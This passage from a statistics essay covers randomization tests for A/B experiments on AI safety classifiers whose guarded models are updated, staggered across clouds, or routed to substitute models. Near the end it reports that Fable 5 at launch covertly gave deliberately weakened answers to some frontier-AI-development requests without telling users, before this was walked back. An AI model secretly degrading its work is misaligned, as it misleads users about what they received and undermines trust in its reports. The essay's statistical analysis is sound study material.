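| Total | 600 | 20 (3.3%) | 1,400 | 100 (7.1%) |

Within each half, the two arms have the same rate. But arm B's overall rate is more than double arm A's, because most of arm B's traffic went to the new model.

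An analyst who shuffles 600 A labels and 1,400 B labels freely will find an average of 84 of the 120 harmful answers (70%) in arm B, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The observed 100 is about 3.3 standard deviations higher, which gives a one-sided p-value of roughly 1 in 2,000. The correct redraw gives each of the 20 early harmful answers a 50% chance of being in arm B and each of the 100 late ones a 90% chance. The expected number is 10 + 90 = 100, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.09) = 3.7. The observed count equals the expected number, and the one-sided p-value is a little over one half.

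The error can also reverse a real difference. If classifier B had let through 30% fewer harmful answers than A, arm B would have had 7 before the update and 63 after, for an overall rate of 5%, still above arm A's 3.3%.

Free shuffling would have been harmless if 70% of the traffic had gone to arm B throughout. It fails when the split and the harm rate change together, as in the earlier example of risky and ordinary requests. A company usually knows which requests it treats as risky, but it may not know that the model changed. The correct redraw does not require the date of the update, because it uses only the assignment probabilities, which the company sets itself.

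### When the split follows the results

Some experiments send more traffic to whichever arm is doing better, which in medicine is called response-adaptive randomization. Simon and Simon (2011), in *Using randomization tests to preserve type I error*, examined how a time trend affects this method. They simulated trials with 50 patients and two equivalent treatments. The first ten patients had an even chance of either treatment. After that, the probability of receiving the new treatment was a statistic between 0 and 1 that measured how well that treatment had done so far. In half of the simulations, average outcomes also rose by ten standard deviations over the trial, a far steeper trend than most updates would cause.

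A standard rank test at the 5% level wrongly rejected the null hypothesis in 4.9% of the adaptive trials without the trend and in 20.5% of those with it. Adaptive randomization gives the treatment that leads early by luck more of the later patients, whose outcomes are better anyway, so its lead grows. With even randomization, the false rejection rate was 5.0% despite the trend.

Simon and Simon explain the mechanism with a more extreme design. The first ten patients are split evenly between two treatments, and the remaining 40 all get the one that looks better. If the later outcomes are all higher than the first ten, the losing arm's five patients all rank in the bottom ten. A test that treats those five as a random draw from all 50 gives that result a probability below 0.00012. It therefore rejects the null hypothesis almost every time, even though the treatments do not differ.

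Their remedy is to rerun the adaptive rule for every redraw. The outcomes stay in their original order, the program assigns the first ten patients afresh, and the rule computes each later probability from the redrawn labels. With this test, the error rate under the trend was 5.0%. They also proved that the test keeps its significance level if, given the earlier outcomes, the next patient's outcome does not depend on earlier assignments. An update that affects both arms equally meets this condition whatever its size or timing. When they broke the condition by letting each outcome rise with the current assignment probability, the error rate was 6.4% in 1,000 simulated trials. The excess is small, but outcomes in that simulation responded only weakly to the probabilities, and a stronger response could make it larger. Proschan and Dodd (2019) likewise conclude in *Re-randomization tests in clinical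 trials* that such tests are valid in a wide range of settings but have limitations that simple examples can expose.

Adapting assignment to the results also reduces power. In Simon and Simon's simulations without a trend, adaptive randomization detected an effect 76% of the time with 50 patients and 85% with 100, when equal randomization would have detected it 90% of the time. A company with plenty of traffic would probably lose less power, but to run the test it would have to store the exact assignment rule, including any delay before grades reached the rule.

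### A shift in both arms and a shift in one

*Using Randomization Tests to Address Disruptions in Clinical Trials* reports a simulation that compares a shift common to both arms with a shift in only one. A random half of the participants receive the treatment (Tᵢ = 1) and the rest do not (Tᵢ = 0). Each outcome is normal with variance 1, and its mean is

- δTᵢ + ϑᵢ when the disruption shifts both arms,
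- δTᵢ + Tᵢϑᵢ when it shifts only the treated arm.

Here δ is the treatment effect, and ϑᵢ is 0 for participants before the disruption and θ for those after it. The simulation sets δ to 0 to measure false rejections. To measure power, it sets δ to 0.556, because an undisturbed trial would detect an effect of that size 80% of the time. The paper reports that the error rate and the power are "maintained" when the shift affects both arms and "inflated" when a large shift affects only one.

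The test is still valid despite the inflated error rate. When δ is 0 and the shift affects only treated participants, someone who enters after the disruption has an expected outcome of θ with the treatment and 0 without it. The assignment makes a difference, so the sharp null is false and a rejection is correct. In a trial of 100 people with a shift of 1 halfway through, the average effect is 0.5, and a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect it about 65% of the time. That 65% is an error rate only for a different null, δ = 0, which says that the treatments would not have differed without the disruption. The plain randomization test does not test that hypothesis. Whether it is the right one to test depends on which effect the experimenter wants to measure.

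The paper attributes the test's robustness to the disruption being independent of the treatment assignment. This wording can mislead, because the timing of the disruption in the second model is also independent of the assignment, even though the disruption affects the arms differently.

The claim about power is harder to accept. An effect of 0.556 gives 80% power in a two-sided test with about 100 participants. A common shift of θ halfway through increases the standard deviation of the difference in means by a factor of √(1 + θ²/4), and the approximate power is then:

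| Shift θ, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 80% | 78% | 71% | 51% | 34% |

An unstratified test therefore keeps roughly the same power only if the shift is small compared with the ordinary spread of the outcomes. The drop in power from 0.93 to 0.61 that Rosenberger reports came from the same allocation rule. He too recommends randomization tests for disrupted trials because they retain their "operating characteristics" when patients vary, but his table supports this for the error rate and not for power.

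Phillips and van der Laan (2024), in *Invited Discussion on "Randomization Tests to Address Disruptions in Clinical Trials"*, describe the consequences more accurately. A disruption can change the variance of the estimate, and therefore the power, and it can change how the result is interpreted. One of their suggestions is to keep enrolling participants until the estimated variance is small enough. They also doubt that a disrupted trial needs a randomization test, and ask for a demonstration that no other method is valid.

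The simulations here do not give a reason to prefer the randomization test. When the split stayed even throughout, the standard tests also kept their error rates under a time trend. When the split changed, an analyst could weight each request by its known assignment probability and get a sound estimate from a large sample without knowing when the model changed. That estimate would also show the size of the difference, which a p-value does not. The randomization test's advantage is that its guarantee is exact at any sample size and requires no model of how outcomes changed over time. This matters most when harmful answers are so rare that even a large sample of requests contains only a handful.

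### Silent updates and known updates

The company can run a valid test without knowing about the update, but if it does know, the same test can give a misleading answer. Senn explains why with a game of dice. A statistician must state the probability that a red die and a black die will add up to ten. Before either roll, it is 1/12. If the red die rolls first and the statistician sees it, the probability becomes 0 for a red score of 1, 2 or 3 and 1/6 for a score of 4, 5 or 6. If the red die rolls out of sight, the answer is still 1/12. The red die stands for a factor that affects outcomes in a trial. Randomization lets the analyst use the probability distribution of a factor that nobody observed, but the analyst must still account for any factor that was observed.

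The eight requests show the same thing. Suppose the company picked four at random for arm B and the sharp null is true. Because so few requests allow only coarse p-values, the company tests at the 25% level. The test rejects only for the 17 lists that put three or four late requests in arm B, so its error rate over all 70 lists is 17/70, or 24%, which is below the 25% level. But a company that knows the date of the update can count the late requests in arm B. Given that count, the error rate is 100% if there are three or four and zero otherwise, so the 24% is correct only as an average over all the lists.

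With a silent update, the company cannot make that count, and the unstratified test is a fair summary of what it knows. This remains true even if a long experiment includes dozens of silent updates and at least one is unevenly split between the arms. The philosopher John Worrall raised a similar concern, arguing that among indefinitely many hidden factors, some are likely to be unbalanced. Senn replies that their joint effect is what matters, and that this effect also makes outcomes vary within each arm, so the analysis can take it into account. In a randomization test, the fixed outcomes already include the effects of every silent update, and the redraws show how large a difference uneven splits tend to produce.

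If the company knows the date of the update, it can easily use that date in two ways, even if it did not plan for an update. One way is to redraw only lists that keep the observed number of requests in each arm before and after the change. Posch (2020), in *Salvaging type 1 error rate control by randomisation tests*, recommends this stratified test for trials that change their outcome measure partway through, when the arm sizes at that point are known. In the eight-request example, 36 of the 70 lists put two requests from each half in arm B, and the p-value is 1/36 again. The test is valid because lists with the same split are equally likely, so the error bound holds for every split and therefore overall. According to *Exploring Stratification Strategies for Population‐ Versus Randomization‐Based Inference*, it was once difficult or impossible to compute such a test for a trial that had not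 stratified its assignment, but it no longer is.

The other way is to adjust the outcomes first. Rosenberger describes fitting a model that leaves out the treatment and treating its residuals as the fixed outcomes. Here the model is the mean of each half. Subtracting it leaves −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5 in both halves, and of the 70 lists only the observed one gives arm B all four positive values. The p-value is therefore 1/70, or 0.014. The adjustment doesn't use the arm labels, so it is the same for every redraw.

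Labels still need to be shuffled separately before and after the update, even if the arms were balanced in each period. Senn (2011), in *Seven Myths of Randomisation in Clinical Trials*, reanalyzed a trial in which patients with bed-wetting took a drug and a placebo for 14 days each. Patients had about 2.2 more dry nights on the drug, whichever way he analyzed the data. Shuffling all the labels freely gave a p-value of 0.034, while swapping them only within patients, as the design required, gave 0.0014. Differences between patients could not have affected the comparison, but shuffling freely added them to the uncertainty. A company that balances its arms before and after an update but shuffles labels across the whole experiment makes the same mistake.

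The company should decide how to treat updates before it sees the results by arm. In a final variant of Senn's game, nobody says beforehand whether the statistician will see the red die. If it would have been revealed only for a score of 4, 5 or 6, then not seeing it means a total of ten is impossible. An analyst who looks for an update only after a disappointing unstratified result creates a similar problem. In the eight-request example with 70 lists, suppose the analyst computes both the unstratified p-value and the one that keeps the split fixed, and reports the smaller. At the 10% level, the unstratified test rejects for 7 lists and the stratified test adds 4 more, so the true error rate is 11/70, or nearly 16%.

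## An update that reaches one arm only, or that the arms bring about

Suppose the update in the running example reaches only arm B. Arm A would stay at 2% and have about 20 harmful answers among its 1,000 requests. Arm B would have about 10 before the update and 50 after it. The one-sided p-value is the probability of at least 60 heads in 80 fair coin flips, about 0.000004. The company would probably conclude that classifier B lets through three times as many harmful answers as classifier A, even if the two classifiers were copies of the same program.

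As in the simulated clinical trials where a disruption shifted only the treated participants, the p-value is still valid. Rejecting the sharp null is also correct, because the null is false when arm B has a different model. But it would be a mistake to interpret a difference between the arms as a difference between the classifiers.

### What the test compares when the versions differ

Write Yᵢ(c, v) for the result of request i if classifier c handles it and version v of the model answers it, and Vᵢ(A) and Vᵢ(B) for the versions that the request would meet in each arm. For now, assume that only a request's own arm matters. The sharp null is then

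Yᵢ(A, Vᵢ(A)) = Yᵢ(B, Vᵢ(B)) for every request i,

while the company would usually like to test a "classifier null":

Yᵢ(A, v) = Yᵢ(B, v) for every request i and every version v.

If every request would get the same model version in either arm, so that Vᵢ(A) = Vᵢ(B), the classifier null implies the sharp null, and rejecting the sharp null is evidence against both. If the versions differ between the arms, the classifier null can be true while the sharp null is false, so a rejection is no longer evidence against the classifier null. The effects of the update and the classifier can also cancel. If the update made arm B's model five times as likely as arm A's to write harmful answers, and classifier B missed one-fifth the share of harmful answers that classifier A did, the two arms would have equal rates of missed harmful answers.

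Statisticians call this the problem of multiple versions of treatment, and the versions are hidden if nobody records them. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of surgery, where the outcome depends on the surgeon. They show that researchers can estimate the overall effect of surgery without knowing who operated on whom, provided they account for anything that influences both the choice of treatment and the choice of surgeon. In a randomized trial there is no such common cause. The estimate compares everyone having surgery, each with the surgeon they would have been given, with nobody having surgery. A claim that surgery is better on average therefore refers to the current practice for assigning surgeons. The treatment that did worse might do better under another practice, for instance if hospitals had rarely used its best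 version.

In the classifier experiment, the treatment is a classifier together with whatever model comes with it. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that the overall effect may be just what a patient who cannot choose the surgeon needs to know. Whether it is what the company needs to know depends on whether the link between arm and model will outlast the experiment. A classifier that sends difficult requests to another model will keep doing so after launch, so the company should count the consequences as part of the classifier's effect. But if arm B got a new model a month early because of the cloud service it used, the link disappears when the rollout ends, and the overall effect applies to an arrangement that no longer exists.

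### A classifier built on the model that changes

Probes, the classifiers most exposed to updates of the guarded model, are in commercial use. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a probe reads Claude Opus 5's activations on every request and sends anything it flags as a cybersecurity risk to a second model for further review. A classifier built by prompting the same rented model can also change when that model is updated.

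Suppose classifier A is a separate system that reads only text and classifier B is a probe. An update after request 1,000 changes the guarded model in both arms but changes the classifier only in arm B. Suppose also that all 2,000 requests are harmless, and that classifier A flags 1% of them throughout while classifier B's rate rises from 1% to 15%, as in Shire and Kim's worst case. Arm A will then have about 10 wrongly flagged requests and arm B about 80 (5 before the update and 75 after), which gives a p-value below one in a trillion.

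The test is also valid here, and the classifiers really did behave differently. But the rejection does not show that probes are a poor way to detect harm. The experiment tested a probe whose threshold nobody had adjusted to the new model, and the update hardly affected how well Shire and Kim's probe ranked prompts, so a new threshold might have fixed most of the problem. The 80 wrongly flagged requests are a fair indication of the errors to expect if the company would leave the threshold unchanged in practice because it would not hear about silent updates, but they greatly overstate the problem if it would recalibrate after each update.

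### A rollout that separates the arms

An update can reach some customers before others. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, which cut switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates the change to August 6, 2026 on Claude, its apps and Claude Platform, the company's service for developers. The change was "to follow" on Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry.

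Suppose a company had sent arm A through Claude Platform and arm B through Bedrock during the interval. It would have compared two sets of biology safeguards along with its own two classifiers. If the old safeguards diverted 200 of every 1,000 requests to the weaker model, the new ones, in arm A, would divert about 30. Arm A would then tend to get better answers, whatever the company's classifiers did.

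Cloud platforms can also differ in how they treat a blocked request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes a setting that automatically retries the request on another model. In June 2026 the setting worked on Anthropic's own API and on Claude Platform on AWS, but not on Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry. Customers on those three had to build the retry into their own software, or the user would get a refusal.

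In all these cases, the p-value is valid for a test of the classifier and cloud together, and rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the combination changed at least one outcome.

A staggered rollout is harmless when both arms use every cloud in the same way. If some of the company's customers reach the model through Bedrock and others through Claude Platform, and the company assigns each customer to an arm by coin flip, the coin does not affect which cloud a customer uses. It therefore does not affect the version either, and the condition for a common update holds. A staggered rollout causes a problem only when the arm determines the cloud, account or access key, so using a single key for both arms helps.

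The problem remains even if the provider chooses at random which arm gets the update. Suppose each arm has its own key, and the provider flips one coin to decide which key gets the new model. Before the flip, every request has the same chance of a harmful answer in either arm. But the flip sets the version for all of an arm's roughly 1,000 requests at once, so the company has only two units for comparing versions, however many requests it sends. If the two versions give harmful answers at rates of 2% and 10%, one arm will have about 20 harmful answers and the other about 100. The test will then reject almost every time, in favor of A in half of the experiments and B in the other half.

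If the company knows which version served each request, it can study the versions separately and still make the overall comparison. Hasegawa, Deshpande and colleagues (2017), in *Causal inference with two versions of treatment*, developed a method for this in a study of whether high school football harms memory later in life. They matched 591 former players with 1,290 men who had not played football. Some of these controls had played no sport, and others had played a sport without collisions, such as baseball.

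The method reports two intervals. The first uses all participants and assumes a single effect. In the original study, it ran from 0.31 fewer to 0.10 more words remembered on a test. The second is wide enough to cover both effects if the two kinds of control differ, and reporting it does not widen the first. For a rollout that reaches only arm B, the company would compare B's requests on each version with A's requests from the same period. The method assumes a continuous outcome, such as a harmfulness score, and an effect that is the same for every unit with a given version. It also requires a record of the versions, which a silent update does not leave.

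### A classifier that decides which model answers

The arm and the model version are most closely linked when the classifier selects the model. In Fable 5, flagged requests about biology, chemistry and the life sciences go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's apps, the rest of the conversation stays with that Opus model unless the user switches back, so one flagged request can determine the version for every later message.

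Developers have to turn on this switching themselves. Bricken and colleagues explain that once it is on, later turns of a flagged conversation may go straight to the substitute model without the usual marker of a switch. They warn that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a substitute answers, and they point to a usage record that lists the models that ran.

OpenAI's ChatGPT also changes models mid-conversation, but it does so to handle sensitive and emotional topics with extra care. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test of a safety router that could send messages on these topics to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The router chose a model for each message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT named the active model if the user asked. In October, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI*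 (2025) said the router would instead send such conversations to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model.

Diversion can thus make an answer less capable, as Anthropic intends, or more careful, as OpenAI intends. The p-value is valid in both cases if the company scores the answer the user finally received, whichever model wrote it. A rejection shows that the classifier, together with the models it routes to, changed at least one outcome. The company usually wants to know this, since the routing will continue after the experiment.

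Some diversions are invisible to the customer. When Fable 5 was released on June 9, 2026, it gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* lists the methods Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, its published safety report: changes to the prompt, steering vectors (which alter the model's internal activations), and a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that these methods would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

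Researchers protested, and a day after the release Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company would make the safeguard visible and openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard at first. The company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one can target requests more narrowly and was quicker to ship.

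Until the change, one model name covered more than one version, and customers could not see which they had received. This alone would not have damaged an experiment, because the safeguard responded to a request's content and not to its arm. With 0.03% of ordinary requests affected, 2,000 of them would also contain fewer than one affected request on average. It would have damaged the experiment if one classifier had blocked or rewritten more of the affected requests than the other before they reached Anthropic.

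### Why the diverted requests must stay in the comparison

A company that wants to know how well the main model serves its users may be tempted to drop the requests that another model answered. Suppose each arm receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are hard and 900 ordinary. Hard requests get an unhelpful answer 60% of the time and ordinary ones 5% of the time, whichever classifier handles them and whichever model answers. The classifiers differ only in how many hard requests they divert:

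| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard requests diverted | 50 | 10 |
| Unhelpful answers, all 1,000 requests | 60 + 45 = 105 (10.5%) | 60 + 45 = 105 (10.5%) |
| Requests answered by the main model | 950 | 990 |
| Unhelpful answers among those | 30 + 45 = 75 (7.9%) | 54 + 45 = 99 (10.0%) |

The arms are equal over all requests. Classifier A looks better among the retained requests, but only because it removed more of the hard ones from its own record. With 1,000 requests per arm, the gap of 2.1 percentage points is about 1.6 standard errors, so a test might miss it. With 10,000 per arm, the gap is about 5.1 standard errors, and a test would almost always lead to the false conclusion that A is better.

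The randomization test fails here because the set of retained requests depends on the assignment. Some hard requests in arm B reached the main model only because they were in arm B. If a redraw moves such a request to arm A, it should drop out of the data, but the analyst cannot know which requests arm A would have diverted. Shuffling the labels of the retained requests therefore does not reproduce the data that other random assignments would have produced. Hasegawa and colleagues warn more generally that adjusting for events after the start of treatment can create bias where there was none.

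Independent testers of Fable 5 had a version of this problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The diversion rate varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench, leaving no Fable 5 answers to score. On the others, a score based only on Fable 5's own answers would cover only the prompts its classifiers let through.

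The safe primary analysis keeps every request in its randomly assigned arm. To also compare only answers from the main model, the company can run both classifiers on every incoming request and keep the requests that both would let through, a group known as a principal stratum. This works when the classifiers' verdicts depend only on the incoming text, because the assignment then doesn't affect which requests are in the group. If classifier A's 50 diverted requests include B's 10, each arm keeps 50 hard requests and 900 ordinary ones, and both arms have a rate of 7.9%.

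An update to the substitute model is easy to overlook because it affects only diverted requests. Fable 5's flagged biology questions went to Opus 4.8 at launch in June and to Opus 5 by August. Suppose such a change lowers the share of unhelpful answers to diverted hard requests from 60% to 40%. Arm A's overall rate falls to 9.5% and arm B's falls only to 10.3%, even though the main model is unchanged and both arms use the same endpoint. The p-value remains valid, but classifier A's advantage comes entirely from the new substitute.

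### When the provider or the users react

The experiment's own traffic can also prompt an update. The provider may retrain a model on that traffic, retune a threshold or ban an account, and users may rephrase a request after a refusal. Anthropic tells users that editing a blocked message before retrying often helps, and it uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to refine its safeguards. For Opus 5 and its successor, Anthropic also considers "a range of account trust signals". If these signals include earlier attacks, a classifier that lets more attacks through to Anthropic could lead to stricter safeguards for the whole account, including later requests in the other arm.

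Statisticians call it interference when one unit's outcome depends on another unit's treatment. The sharp null rules it out, because it requires each unit's outcome to be the same under every complete list of assignments, not just under either treatment for that unit. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) extends this to treatments given one after another, where each outcome may depend on all treatments so far. Three steps have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 potential outcomes, and in the running example the last request alone has 2²⁰⁰⁰. Under the paper's null, all the potential outcomes at each step are equal. The test is then exact for any series of outcomes, provided that the assignment probabilities do not depend on future outcomes. Bojinov and Shephard developed it partly for a hedge fund that randomly assigned orders to human traders or to a computer.

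The p-value thus remains valid for the null over whole lists, however the provider reacts. This null usually holds when the two classifiers treat every request identically, because the provider then sees the same traffic under every random assignment. It has the same reasons to retrain or to ban an account, and the same users rephrase their requests.

The exception is an update made in reaction to the comparison itself. Suppose the classifiers are identical, so each harmful answer is equally likely to occur in either arm, and an employee keeps count of these answers. As soon as arm B is far enough ahead for a one-sided p-value of 0.05 or less, the employee complains and the provider patches the model, which ends the harmful answers. Otherwise they continue until there have been 20. The patch therefore stops the count when the difference looks significant. In 3.1% of experiments the first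 five harmful answers are all in arm B, and in another 2.0% arm B first reaches the threshold with seven of the first eight. When all such paths are included, a test at the 5% level rejects 9.9% of the time.

These rejections are correct for the null over whole lists, because with different coin flips the provider would not have patched the model and later requests would have ended differently. They are false alarms if taken as evidence that the classifiers differ. In general, a rejection under interference shows only that some other list would have changed some request's outcome, which could happen through the classifier or through someone's reaction to earlier requests.

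An even split also doesn't show what will happen once one classifier handles all the traffic. The company wants to compare a path on which every request gets A with one on which every request gets B, but an experiment with mixed arms includes neither. Bojinov and Shephard describe this comparison as the effect that has received the most attention in the literature. If the provider tightens its safeguards in proportion to the attacks it receives, and A lets more attacks through than B, the provider will respond more strongly to a company that uses A for everything than it did at any point in the experiment.

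If the company flips a coin for every request, about half of the rephrased requests that follow a block by classifier A will go to classifier B, and any harm that results will count against B. Similarly, if one flagged message moves the rest of a conversation to a substitute model, that model will also answer later messages assigned to the other arm. Assigning whole conversations or users instead keeps most of these effects in the arm that caused them.

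### What conditional randomization tests can recover

The company may want to test separately whether a request's own arm matters and whether the arms of other requests matter. The plain randomization test cannot do this, because neither null is sharp. For example, the hypothesis that other requests' arms are irrelevant does not determine how request 17 would have ended in its other arm. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) explains that redrawing anyway can give an invalid p-value, because the null determines the outcomes of only some units for each new list, and those units change from list to list.

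A conditional randomization test uses only a subset of units, called focal units, and a subset of lists for which the null does determine every focal outcome. To test for interference, *Detecting Treatment Interference under the K-Nearest-Neighbors Interference Model* (2022) keeps the focal units' own treatments fixed and redraws everyone else's. In the running example, the analyst could proceed as follows:

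1. Choose 1,000 of the 2,000 requests at random as focal requests, without looking at the outcomes.
2. Compute a statistic from their outcomes only, such as the correlation between a harmful answer and the number of arm A requests among the 50 nonfocal requests before it.
3. Keep the focal requests in their arms, flip new coins for the other 1,000, and recompute the statistic.

If other requests' arms make no difference, the focal outcomes would have been the same under every redraw of the nonfocal arms, so the p-value is exact even if the classifiers differ. But as *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) notes, such a test detects only the effects of nonfocal units on focal ones. It would also have little power to detect a provider's slow reaction to the overall mix of traffic. The share of the 1,000 nonfocal requests in arm A has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage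 points, so almost every redraw would lead to nearly the same reaction.

The choice of subset largely determines the power. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Randomization Tests of Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2019) treats that choice as a search problem. The search can be pictured as a table with a row for each unit and a column for each possible list, with a mark wherever the null covers the unit's situation. Any fully marked block that includes the observed list can be used for a test, if the analyst fixes the division into blocks beforehand. Rejecting the null for the units in the block means rejecting it for all units, since the null makes a claim about every unit. Large blocks tend to give more power, but Yanagi and Sei (2022), in *Improving Randomization Tests under Interference Based on Power Analysis*, show that size is not enough. If every unit in a block is in the same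 situation under every list, the statistic never changes and the test has no power.

*Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (Basse, Feller and Toulis, 2017) lets the choice of focal units, those whose outcomes are compared, depend on the observed assignment. This avoids choosing units that carry no information. The paper considers trials that first pick households at random and then treat one random person in each. To test whether the treatment affects other household members, the analyst picks one untreated person from every household and compares those who live with a treated person with those who do not. Shuffling the households' treatment labels among these people gives an exact p-value. In a study of school absenteeism in Philadelphia, the method had about a third more power than the alternatives.

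A company with many customer accounts could copy this design. It would use classifier B for one random conversation in each of a random half of the accounts, and classifier A for every other conversation. It would then take one classifier A conversation from each account and compare the two halves. This would test whether using B in one conversation changed the outcome of another in the same account.

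The same logic can isolate the effect of a request's own arm. Suppose the company flips a coin for every request, each account sends a fixed set of requests, and reactions never spread from one account to another. The analyst picks one request per account, redraws the arms of those requests, and keeps all the other arms fixed. If a request's own arm makes no difference, given the arms of the other requests, the chosen requests would have had the same outcomes under any redraw. This test has a much smaller sample. With 2,000 requests from 100 accounts, it uses 100 outcomes.

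If all traffic goes through a single account, and any request may affect every later one, the test can redraw the assignment of only one request, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/2. To learn more, the company would have to assume something about the reaction, for instance that it fades within an hour.

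## What the test says when the classifiers' difference changes with the update

Two different classifiers almost never satisfy the sharp null. Suppose each would let through 50 harmful answers in the same 1,000 requests, but only 30 of those answers would get through both. Their error rates are equal, yet 40 requests would have a different outcome in the other arm. A company that expects this may wonder why it should test a hypothesis it already believes is false.

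The main alternative comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman. His average null allows effects on single requests, in either direction, as long as they cancel:

(1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(B) − Yᵢ(A)] = 0.

Here each outcome depends only on the request's own arm, and when the model samples its answers, probabilities replace outcomes. Neyman and Fisher argued over the two hypotheses at the Royal Statistical Society in 1935, and statisticians still disagree. *In which I side with Neyman over Fisher* (2013) takes Neyman's side but also reports Senn's view that the average null generally makes no sense. In *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, Ding (2014) recalls an older complaint that both hypotheses are artificial, because one requires every effect to be exactly zero and the other requires the average effect to be exactly zero.

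The average null is closer to what the company has to decide, and rejecting the sharp null does not settle which classifier is better. Suppose a grader scores harm from 1 to 10. Every request in arm A scores 2, while in arm B eight out of nine requests score 1 and the ninth scores 10, so both means are 2. A test based on ranks would correctly reject the sharp null, and the result would seem to favor B because most of its scores are lower. But average harm is the same in both arms, and all of the worst cases occur in B.

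### A difference that reverses

An update can also hide a real difference from a test that compares overall means. Suppose 500 requests go to each arm before the update and 500 after it, with these results:

| | Arm A: harmful answers | Arm B: harmful answers | B minus A | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 25 (5%) | 10 (2%) | −3 points | −2.6 |
| After the update | 25 (5%) | 40 (8%) | +3 points | 1.9 |
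| Total | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) | 0 | 0 |

The z value is the difference divided by its standard error. Classifier B was better with the old model and appears to be worse with the new one. The pooled difference is exactly zero, so a test based on it gives a p-value of 1, and collecting more data with the same rates would not help.

The sharp null is false here, and a different statistic can detect that. The company computes the absolute z value in each period and keeps the larger, which is 2.58. It then redraws the assignment many times, with 500 requests in each arm in each period, and computes the same statistic for each redraw. The p-value is the share of redraws in which the statistic is at least 2.58, about 0.025. The first period alone would give about 0.015. Using both periods raises the p-value because either one can produce a large z value by chance. The earlier proof of validity covers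 this statistic too.

The company can also check which period accounts for the result. Across redraws, the larger of the two z values exceeds about 2.24 only 5% of the time, and only the difference before the update exceeds this threshold. The data therefore support an effect with the old model, but the apparent reversal after the update could still be chance. This analysis requires a boundary between the periods that does not depend on the results by arm, which is harder to find if the provider does not announce the update.

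Medical statisticians have the same problem when a treatment's effect changes during follow-up. Lee and Lee (2024), in *A Randomization-Based Method for Evaluating Time-Varying Treatment Effects*, note that a test that adds up the differences at all times can dilute a difference at one time. They test several time points and combine the results into one overall test. Their motivating data are 1,474 matched pairs of older Koreans, with one socially active person and one inactive person in each pair. Survival differed most between the two groups from the fourth to the tenth year.

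The maximum can be less sensitive than the pooled test. If B had been worse in both periods, with a z value of 2 each time, the pooled test would give a p-value of about 0.005 and the maximum about 0.09. The sum of the two squared z values is a compromise, with a p-value of about 0.02 in that case and 0.006 in the reversal. The company has to choose the statistic in advance.

### When the test also works for the average null

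A rejection based on the maximum is not evidence against the average null, which holds exactly in the table above. The plain difference in harm rates is more useful for testing the average null. When outcomes are 0 or 1, a test designed for the sharp null often also controls its error rate for the average null, at least in large samples.

To see why, let r_A and r_B be the harm rates in the two arms, n_A and n_B the numbers of requests, and N their total. The redraws treat all outcomes as one pool with overall rate r, so the redrawn difference has variance

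r(1 − r) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B).

The real difference has a variance of at most

r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B.

Subtracting the second from the first gives, apart from terms that vanish in large samples, the expression that Ding derives:

(1/n_A − 1/n_B) × [r_B(1 − r_B) − r_A(1 − r_A)] + (r_B − r_A)²/N.

If the rates are equal, both terms are zero. The variance of a 0/1 outcome depends only on its mean, so arms with equal means have equal variances, and the redraws have the right amount of noise or slightly too much.

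That argument compares the arms over the whole experiment. It can fail when the company compares them within each period, because the arms' rates can differ in every period even though the differences cancel. Suppose the rates are those from the reversal, each period has 10,000 requests, and every request in a given arm and period has the same chance of harm. The company splits traffic evenly before the update and sends 10% to arm B afterward, on a schedule it fixed in advance. Its statistic is the average of the two within-period differences, which has an expected value of zero. After the update, arm B has fewer requests and more variable outcomes than arm A, so the first term is negative and the redraws understate the noise. A test at the 5% level rejects about 9% of the time. If arm B had received 90% of the later traffic instead, the test would reject about 2% of the time.

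With an even split in both periods, the first term is zero and the second cannot be negative. The test is then conservative, however much the update changes the difference between the classifiers.

Graded scores are riskier, because two arms can have the same mean and very different variances. The redraws in effect pair each arm's variance with the other arm's size. Suppose 100 requests in arm B have scores with a standard deviation of 3, and 900 in arm A have scores with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the difference in means is about 9/100 + 1/900 = 0.091, but the redraws give 9/900 + 1/100 = 0.02. A test at the 5% level would then reject about a third of the time even when the means are equal. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that this rate can approach 100% in extreme cases. They also warn that if one mean is slightly higher, nearly half of all experiments can end in a rejection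 that points to the wrong arm.

### Dividing by the standard error

The remedy is to studentize the statistic, which means dividing the difference by an estimate of its own standard error:

t = (mean of B − mean of A) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B),

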